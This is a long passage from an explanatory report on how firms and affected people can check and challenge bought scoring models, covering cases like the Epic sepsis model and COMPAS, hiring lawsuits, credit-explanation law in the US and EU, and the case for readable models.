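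If so, the model was hardly a black box to a hospital that examined it. It was a logistic regression, so anyone with the formula could calculate exact attributions. The health news site STAT reported that the model counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A clinician who saw "antibiotics ordered" near the top of the list of attributions could have worked out that the alarm depended partly on doctors already suspecting sepsis. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, confirmed that this was a serious problem. The model did little better than guessing when they counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

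Attributions could not have revealed how many patients the model missed. For each missed patient, they would have correctly attributed the low score to a normal temperature or blood count. The researchers found the failures by comparing scores with outcomes, which any hospital with its own records could have done.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. According to STAT, the company changed the definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training makes sense because the earlier model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's report on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. A single accuracy figure from a vendor is therefore a poor guide to how well the model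 will work in a particular hospital.

### A health score that predicted spending

The sepsis model had a suitable target but predicted it poorly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that was accurate but predicted the wrong outcome for its use. US hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. They treated a high score as a sign of poor health, but the model was built to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year.

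Cost is a poor measure of illness when some people get less care than others. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, so the model gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If Black and white patients with the same score had been equally sick, the Black share of those automatically enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

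The vendor hadn't hidden that the model predicted cost. The model did so about equally well for both groups, so a buyer who checked its predictions against actual spending would have found nothing wrong. The researchers noticed the problem because they also had the patients' medical records and could compare people with the same score by how ill they were.

Race was not an input, so its exact marginal SHAP value would have been zero for every patient. Past spending would probably have ranked high, which might have led a careful reader to ask what the model was predicting. But past spending is also a reasonable sign of illness, so its high rank wouldn't have settled the question. Attributions divide up whatever the model predicts, in this case cost, without showing whether it was the right thing to predict.

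When the researchers contacted the vendor, it reproduced their results on 3.7 million patients. Together they trained a model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The inputs could stay the same because the problem was what the original model had been trained to predict.

### A secret score reconstructed from outside

US courts and prisons buy COMPAS, a product that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe (now called equivant), published the general form of its formula for the risk of violent crime but kept the weights secret. The inputs include the person's age, age at first arrest and history of violence.

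In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had been rated medium or high risk. ProPublica also fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that Black defendants tended to score higher than white defendants of similar age and criminal history.

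In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct the formula from the same county's data. They plotted the scores against age and found that the lowest score at each age followed a smooth curve, although the published formula suggested a straight line. They subtracted this curve from the scores and found that race added little to predictions of the remainder once they took criminal history into account. They concluded that ProPublica's statistical model had probably treated age too crudely, which made an effect of age look like an effect of race.

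A made-up score shows how this can happen. It depends only on age, with 9 points at 20, 4 at 30 and 3 at 40. In one group, half the people are 20 and half are 40. Everyone in a second group is 30. Both groups have an average age of 30, but their average scores are 6 and 4. A surrogate that fits a straight line to age can't attribute this gap to age, so it adds 2 points for belonging to the first group. SHAP applied to the surrogate would then show group membership affecting the score, although the real score doesn't use it.

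This doesn't refute ProPublica's first finding. A score that doesn't use race can still wrongly rate more Black than white defendants as risky, for instance if the groups differ in age or in how often the police arrest them.

The reconstruction is also uncertain, since Rudin and colleagues lacked most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. They found people with long criminal records but low scores, and couldn't tell whether the cause was a typing error or an input they hadn't seen. Jackson and Mendoza of equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, disputed their account in the same journal. The company had said in 2018 that its risk score used only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions served to identify people's needs. But it didn't publish the weights, so outsiders still couldn't check who was right.

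A New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after he received a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he had found a wrong answer on his questionnaire but couldn't show how much it mattered because the weights were secret. SHAP would have compared him with an average prisoner, but he needed to know how much the mistake had changed his score. Running the software again with the correct answer would have shown this exactly.

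### Hiring software and the missing record of what it did

In *Mobley v. Workday*, it isn't clear which applicants the software scored. Workday sells personnel software to employers, and Derek Mobley alleges that its AI recommendations discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 allege that employers using Workday rejected them for almost all of the hundreds of jobs they applied for, without interviewing them, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

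The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. It rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had made Workday their agent by handing over part of their hiring to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed nationwide claims under California law (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026).

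More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse to certify wider groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers decide whether to switch the features on and whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

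One of Workday's arguments shows why rejections alone are weak evidence. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes it hard to blame the software for any particular rejection, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down. A fair comparison would need data on all applicants, including those who got the job.

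Attributions would help only after somebody had established that the software produced a score. Even then, the attribution for age would be zero if the software never received a date of birth, although the year of a degree could reveal the applicant's age almost as well. The lawsuit needs records of everyone the software scored, with each person's age and result. According to Workday, the data that the two sides exchanged don't include age, and the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age.

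Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, in January 2026 over the data that go into its scores. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold collects information from sources such as social media profiles and sells rankings of candidates to large employers, without giving applicants a chance to correct errors. The complaint also alleges that the software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

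The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on reports about consumers. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the law doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The two sides therefore disagree about the source of the information as well as the law.

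If a profile contained a mistake, a faithful attribution would repeat it. It might show that "four jobs in two years" lowered a candidate's ranking without showing that she had held only one job. She could spot the mistake if she saw the explanation, but an employer probably couldn't.

### How vendors' explanation tools did in a planned test

Cases like these overrepresent failures, because researchers and journalists report them and people sue when they have lost something. A bank that uses SHAP to catch a faulty input before launch has little reason to tell anyone. The cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or how often explanations prevent it.

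Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, a US organization that studies financial technology, ran a planned test that doesn't have this problem. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they evaluated tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME, on models that use credit records to predict whether borrowers will default. The models ranged from simple logistic regressions to boosted trees and neural networks.

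| Task | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Naming the features behind a refusal | The better tools named features that changed the predicted risk far more than randomly chosen ones did |
| Giving the same reasons as other tools | Tools often disagreed about the same model |
| Showing an applicant how to get approved | Changing the few features named was often not enough |
| Finding features linked to gaps between groups | Some tools found them, but dropping those features did little to close the gaps |
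| Finding a fairer model | Automated searches found models with smaller gaps and similar accuracy |

No tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people set up the tools as well as which one they used. The good results for refusals matter because lenders most often need to explain refusals. The weaker results for advice on getting approved are unsurprising, since that task calls for counterfactuals.

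The test of refusal reasons has the same weakness as deletion tests, because the altered applicants may be unlike any real ones. The tools were also run with access to the models, so a lender that receives only scores would have to rely on the vendor to run the tools.

### When the seller also supplies the explanation

Relying on the vendor creates a conflict of interest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish between settings where the parties want the same thing from an explanation and settings where they don't. A developer looking for bugs in her own model wants an accurate explanation, but a company explaining why it refused someone may prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

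The vendor usually chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the background data. Complex models have no single correct explanation, so the vendor can try several combinations and hand over the explanation that suits it. In the made-up scorecard, changing the comparison group switched the applicant's main reason from income to balance. A vendor that expected complaints about income could compare everyone with people who just passed and still report only correct numbers.

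A dishonest vendor could go further, since researchers have shown that a provider can make explanations look harmless while the model is not.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that, when interests conflict, such explanations can't provide the transparency European lawmakers want. They add that an examiner with enough access to check an explanation could use that access to test the model directly. For example, the examiner could change the sex on some applications and see whether the scores change.

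This argument is strongest when the examiner already knows what to test. A vendor's explanation can still suggest where to look, as "antibiotics ordered" might have done for the sepsis model. Vendors also have reasons to be honest with their customers, since a lender that finds a false explanation can cancel its contract and perhaps sue.

A loan applicant has no contract with the vendor that she could cancel. The lender may be satisfied with explanations that produce few complaints, even if they leave out the factors that counted most, so the vendor's and the lender's interests can both conflict with hers. Lawsuits such as Mobley's, which could make vendors liable for their customers' decisions, could give vendors more reason to look for faults in their models, but also more reason to keep those faults secret. Trade secrecy makes that easier, although the EU's highest court limited its use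 against people seeking an explanation in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company.

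## What law and supervisors require of the firm that buys the model

A lender that buys a credit model may have to explain it to refused applicants, who have rights under consumer and data protection law, and to bank supervisors, who may ask how the lender knows that the model works. Buying the model rather than building it removes neither duty, although in Europe the vendor may also owe the applicant an explanation.

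### Refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires any firm that regularly lends, bank or not, to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's commentary advises against listing more than four reasons, but the lender can't leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

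The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender's duty to give accurate reasons still applies when its model is too complex for the lender to identify them, so a lender must not use a model that prevents it from doing so. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so the lender has to be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret.

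In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if the real reason was more specific. For example, if a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. This removed the CFPB's interpretation of the law, but the Act still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complex models, and applicants can sue lenders that break it. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B mainly concerned how to define discrimination and left the rules on refusal letters alone. A lender that ignored the circulars today would therefore face much the same legal risk as before, though the CFPB itself would perhaps be less likely to pursue it.

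### What US bank supervisors expect

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, the supervisory guidance on models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes a section on bought models. It accepts that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but applies the same principles to their models as to those banks build themselves. A bank should understand the vendor model's design, the data behind it and its performance. It should also keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and document any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.

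The guidance divides validation into three parts:

| Part of validation | What the bank examines |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense |
| Outcomes analysis | Whether predictions match what later happened |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers and markets change |

The guidance mentions explanation methods only in the first part. It says that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than assessing the theory behind the model. It doesn't name SHAP or LIME, and it sets no standard for how faithful or stable an explanation must be. A bank could therefore use SHAP to examine the design of a vendor's model, but would still need to look at outcomes.

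None of this guidance is binding. SR 26-2 states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, but a footnote adds that they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it offers less to small banks, which are the least able to build their own models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

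SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore may not cover a language model that rates applicants' letters, though it does cover a vendor's boosted trees. Banks still have to decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. The three agencies said in April that they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, but they don't seem to have done so by early December.

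The OCC has since given its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, adopted in an executive order that autumn, and doesn't mean that the systems are smarter than people. In the framework, the OCC (2026) covers credit decisions and lists vendor risk as one of sixteen areas to consider. It suggests judging risk by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple agent that can make payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

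Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework guides examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. But a bank still has to answer examiners' questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions and risk levels, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

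### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives the person affected a broader right. A case about a €10-a-month phone contract made that right clearer. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had arrived at her score, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret.

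The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that earned the same value. To let her check the disclosure, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

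The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case referred by a Vienna court, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of the person's data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complex.

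The explanation is meant to help the person challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a complicated formula or a list of every step would not be concise or intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the assessment used for the refusal differed from the one it had described to her.

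If an explanation might reveal a company's real trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant gets to see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The court ruled that this law couldn't apply here, because a country can't fix the result of the weighing in advance. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore keep some details from CK only if the authority or a court allowed it.

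The company that sold the score owed CK the explanation, not the company that refused her. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the same court had decided that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the buyer relies on it heavily. This reasoning does not apply if the buyer gives the score little weight.

From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain their creditworthiness assessments clearly to applicants who ask, including the logic and risks of any automated processing. This applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can also give their own view and ask a person to review the decision. A lender that bought its model will need the vendor's help with the explanation and would be wise to secure that help in the contract.

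Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the firm that uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit scoring. The firm must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for borrowers.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The European Commission then proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on its definition of a high-risk system, so a refused applicant might find it hard to rely on Article 86 before the postponed rules apply.

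### Canada and the Financial Stability Institute

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, takes a different approach from its US counterparts. Its guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and covers models bought from vendors. The requirements are stricter for riskier models.

*Managing Explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, points out that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could let banks use a hard-to-explain model if it performs better than simpler ones and the bank adds suitable safeguards. This makes sense for a model that predicts a bank's losses, because the bank itself bears most of the cost of a mistake. It doesn't work for refusal letters, because a refused applicant is entitled to reasons however accurate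 the model is.

### Whether attributions meet these duties

SHAP suits the US refusal letter best when the model is a simple scorecard. The CFPB commentary lets a lender identify the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or by any other method that gives substantially similar results. For an additive model, marginal SHAP makes exactly this comparison if the background data consist of all applicants.

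Similarity is harder to define when features interact, because the model then awards no separate points for each factor. With the model that counts savings only for homeowners, the letter to a tenant might cite low savings even though no amount would have changed her score. A lender could catch this mistake by changing the savings figure in her application and asking for a new score.

Conditional SHAP and some default settings also create legal risks, because they can include a factor the model doesn't use or leave out one that belongs in the letter. The lender also has to add any reasons of its own, such as a rule against lending to anyone who has been in their job for less than six months.

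| Duty | What attributions can contribute | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific reasons for a US refusal | A ranking of the factors that lowered the score | A check that each factor counted for this applicant; the lender's own reasons |
| Explanation under the GDPR | A list of the data that influenced the score | A plain account of the procedure; how different data would have changed the result |
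| Validation under SR 26-2 | A way to examine the model's design | Outcomes analysis and monitoring |

Under the GDPR, a chart of SHAP values might be inadequate for the same reason as a formula, because the person who receives it may not understand it. Kaur and colleagues surveyed people with machine-learning experience and found that few could interpret such a chart accurately, so CK could hardly have been expected to. The court also suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. Attributions aren't enough for this, because they can't generally be used to predict what would happen if a feature changed. An explanation card could fill part of this gap.

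CK's case also shows that an explanation can accurately describe the wrong score. If a vendor offers several scores, or has updated its model since the refusal, the lender needs to make sure the explanation describes the score and model version it used.

### Why an odd explanation doesn't overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that LIME, counterfactuals and anchors usually can't show an applicant that a refusal was wrong. At most, they argue, these methods show that the model makes a mistake on a similar case. Researchers often assume that explanations help applicants get a refusal reversed by revealing strange reasons they can object to.

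One example uses the German credit data. A model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive coefficient, which suggests that asking for more money counted in the applicant's favour. The applicant would have good reason to suspect a mistake, but the mistake might be in approving the larger loan, in which case refusing the smaller one was correct.

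In a simple example adapted from their proofs, the lender wants to approve everyone who is more likely than not to repay, but the model's estimates are wrong.

| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

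The applicant in the first row could complain that the model approves somebody almost identical to her. She would be right that it treats them inconsistently, but the mistake was approving the other person. In the last two rows, the model gives the better applicant a lower estimate. LIME could detect this, which would prove that the estimates are wrong, even though both decisions are correct.

For LIME, Freiesleben and colleagues need two further assumptions, that all the altered cases are close to the applicant and that the surrogate fits the model well. LIME's default settings for tabular data don't meet the first, since they draw cases from the whole spread of the training data. A strange coefficient from the default software may therefore not even prove a mistake near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a counterfactual version of Shapley values has this weakness too,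 because it relies on predictions for people very different from the applicant.

The German example is a somewhat unfair test of explanations, because the model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree. It was right for 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. The strange explanation was a sign that no lender should use the model. That sign may not help this applicant get her loan, but it could be valuable to a lender deciding whether to buy.

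### Three stronger grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. Each relies on the lender's own standards, so an applicant doesn't have to persuade the lender to accept a different idea of fairness.

The first is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose the vendor trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random seed, and 60 refuse her while 40 approve her. If the correct decision is to approve her, 60 of the models are wrong. If it is to refuse her, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

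P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is a strong reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that her refusal was wrong. The formula describes the choice of a model before anyone knows its answer. If refusing her is the correct decision, the lender's model was right, even if many other models would have approved her. The formula also assumes that her data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. A lender that only buys scores can't produce this evidence, because only the vendor can retrain the model.

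The second ground is wrong data. If the lender recorded her income as $50,000 when it was $80,000, and the model would have approved her at $80,000, the refusal should not stand. The lender can hardly object, since it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. To use this ground, she needs to see the data the lender holds about her and find out what the model would have decided with the correct data. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire but could not find out how the model would have scored him without it.

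The third ground is evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating can show earlier drafts of an essay, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The model has no field for the contract, so a person has to judge how much it should count.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that perfect predictions based on more information never lead to more wrong decisions on average, but the proof works only if the lender's cut-off is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a lender requires more than 90%, and 100 applicants each seem to have a 94% chance. It approves them all, and about 6 default. If more information had shown that 50 of them were certain to repay and the other 50 had an 88% chance, the lender would have refused the second group, including about 44 people who would have repaid. Its mistakes would have risen from about 6 to about 44.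 It might still have saved money, because a default costs far more than a wrongly refused loan. More evidence improves the lender's decisions by its own standard, but it doesn't always reduce the number of people wrongly refused.

The paper argues that Europeans may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The argument is good for data errors, since people can ask for their data and have mistakes corrected. It is also reasonable for new evidence, because the GDPR lets people express their point of view about a fully automated decision. It is weaker for evidence of how other models would have decided. There it relies partly on a recital (an introductory passage that helps to interpret the law) that asks companies to minimise the risk of errors. But the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires an explanation of the procedure the company "actually applied", and models it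 never used were not part of that procedure.

### The case for counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) see more value in counterfactuals, partly because they require less evidence to contest a decision. They distinguish between evidence that is enough to overturn a decision and evidence that is enough to get it reviewed, and they consider a decision contestable if the applicant can show a serious possibility of error. The man who could have borrowed 1,382 Deutschmarks but not 1,344 would easily meet this standard, even though he couldn't prove that he deserved the loan.

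When the complaint is discrimination, a counterfactual can support the complaint itself as well as trigger a review. Suppose a job applicant learns that the model would have offered him an interview if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. The decision then depended on his race, which the employer isn't allowed to consider, even if he wasn't the best candidate and the model is accurate for people like him. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside, so their theorems don't count against this use of counterfactuals.

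But the applicant has to get the right counterfactual. An employer could truthfully tell him that one more year of experience would have got him the interview, without mentioning race. Software that searches for the smallest change might produce the same answer even if nobody meant to hide anything. Combinations of features also have to be tested, because a model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three such features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

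Like an attribution, a counterfactual on race also misses discrimination through a stand-in such as a postcode.

In other cases, counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find a mistake. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that it would have approved her with a ratio below 40%, and she knew that hers was 30%, she would notice the error. But the bank might instead tell her that it would have approved her with a larger deposit. It would be simpler to show her the ratio it has on file.

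Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask their own questions. Each person could test a limited number of changes, and a case worker could help them choose. For example, someone who knows that a personality test may have picked up a mental illness could ask about the test score. This would make it harder for a company to choose only explanations that suit it. The limit is needed because enough questions could let someone reconstruct the model or learn about other people's data. Case workers also cost money, and they leave open how much expense is reasonable.

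The two papers largely agree on this point, since Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to try different inputs. Both proposals are harder to carry out when the lender has bought the model, because the applicant's questions would have to pass through the lender to the vendor, and the lender can offer her only as many as its contract allows. A lender that pays for each score might reasonably offer ten questions to somebody who disputes a refusal. Ten is far fewer than a LIME explanation needs, and the answers would tell her directly what the model would have decided for the inputs she tried.

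## Ways to check a bought model without relying on attributions

An applicant who disputes a refusal needs answers about her own case. The lender has to decide whether to buy, keep or replace the model, and the best evidence for that often comes from checks that don't use attributions.

### Buying a readable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that firms should use models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some people. If it is right 90% of the time, one applicant in ten gets a false reason, and nobody can tell which applicants are affected.

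This applies most directly to imitations of a model, such as LIME's surrogate. An exact SHAP value is a correct average over the model's scores, but it leaves out most of what the model does. Rudin prefers to call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and past arrears. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest on predicting loan defaults, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

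A list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on the data from Broward County. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found it minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Short models also reduce the chance of typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

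Rudin also argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to read. This multiplicity makes attributions change when a vendor retrains, but it also makes it more likely that the vendor could have sold a readable model that was about as accurate.

Lenders have used readable models for decades. To build a scorecard, an analyst splits each feature into ranges and calculates a weight of evidence for each range. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, give the formula:

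WoE = ln(share of all repayers in the range / share of all defaulters in the range)

If 10% of repayers and 30% of defaulters have less than $1,000 in their account, the weight of evidence for a balance that low is ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. A logistic regression then gives each feature a coefficient, which multiplies its weight. If the coefficient is 1 and 20 points double the odds of repayment, the low balance is worth −32 points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that these points connect a refusal to its reasons.

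An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses curves instead of points. The software trains thousands of small decision trees, each on a single feature, and adds up the trees for each feature to form its curve. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) writes the result as

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where g is a fixed transformation such as the log-odds, β₀ is a constant, and the last sum contains optional terms for pairs of features. The lender can print every curve, and together with the pair terms they are the whole model. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) points out that calculating an EBM's prediction still takes a computer, whereas a person can add up a points table by hand.

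### How much accuracy a readable model costs

On LendingClub loans, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* found an area under the curve of 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for an EBM, all with little tuning. On credit-card data from Taiwan, however, Kanziga and colleagues reported 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost. A plain scorecard can therefore perform almost as well as a more complex model on one set of borrowers and much worse on another.

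A broader comparison comes from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that researchers update as new methods appear. It uses Elo ratings, the system chess players use, and according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. *TabAbax* (2026) prints the ratings from October 2026. These are the results for 38 classification datasets on many subjects:

| Method | Rating | Expected to beat the EBM on | Average gap to the best method |
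| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 21% of datasets | 32% |
| EBM | 1,302 | | 22% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 59% | 20% |
| LightGBM, another boosted-tree method | 1,416 | 66% | 19% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 97% | 4% |

EBMs still perform close to boosted trees, the models most lenders would compare them with, so Rudin's claim has held up fairly well in that comparison. It looks much weaker against LimiX-2 and similar foundation models, which did not exist when Rudin wrote. These are large neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and then read the user's past cases as examples. A lender offered one should test it against an EBM on its own loans, because an average over unrelated datasets can't show how large the gap will be on those loans.

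The buyer should also try several kinds of readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, such as repay and default, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

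Some lenders may prefer a compromise. Kanziga and colleagues add a boosted-tree correction to a logistic scorecard and report how much of each prediction comes from the scorecard. On the Taiwan data, this hybrid matched XGBoost. They also used it to predict who had a bank account in survey data from four East African countries. There, rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a prediction with a scorecard share below 70%. The formula may explain part of this gap, because a correction of 0.05 leaves the scorecard with 92% of the total if its own probability is 0.6, but only 67% if it is 0.1.

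### Replies to Rudin

Additive models lose performance when the outcome depends on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this loss as a trade-off for their readability. The problem is worse for text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, replies to Rudin that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

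Leonelli proposes instead that the language model extract facts from the text and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts can inspect, do the reasoning. A lender could use a simpler version for applicants' letters, in which the language model fills in a form with entries such as "late payments caused by illness" and a scorecard scores the form. Leonelli considers the step from text to form an unsolved problem, because the language model can misread the letter. But a person can check an entry against the letter far more easily than they can check a rating between 0 and 1.

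People can also misread a readable model. In the LendingClub study, the EBM's pair term for income and loan amount seemed to show that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The separate curves for the two features looked sensible. A pair term is a correction added to those curves, so it is misleading when read alone. The researchers found that leaving out all pair terms barely reduced accuracy.

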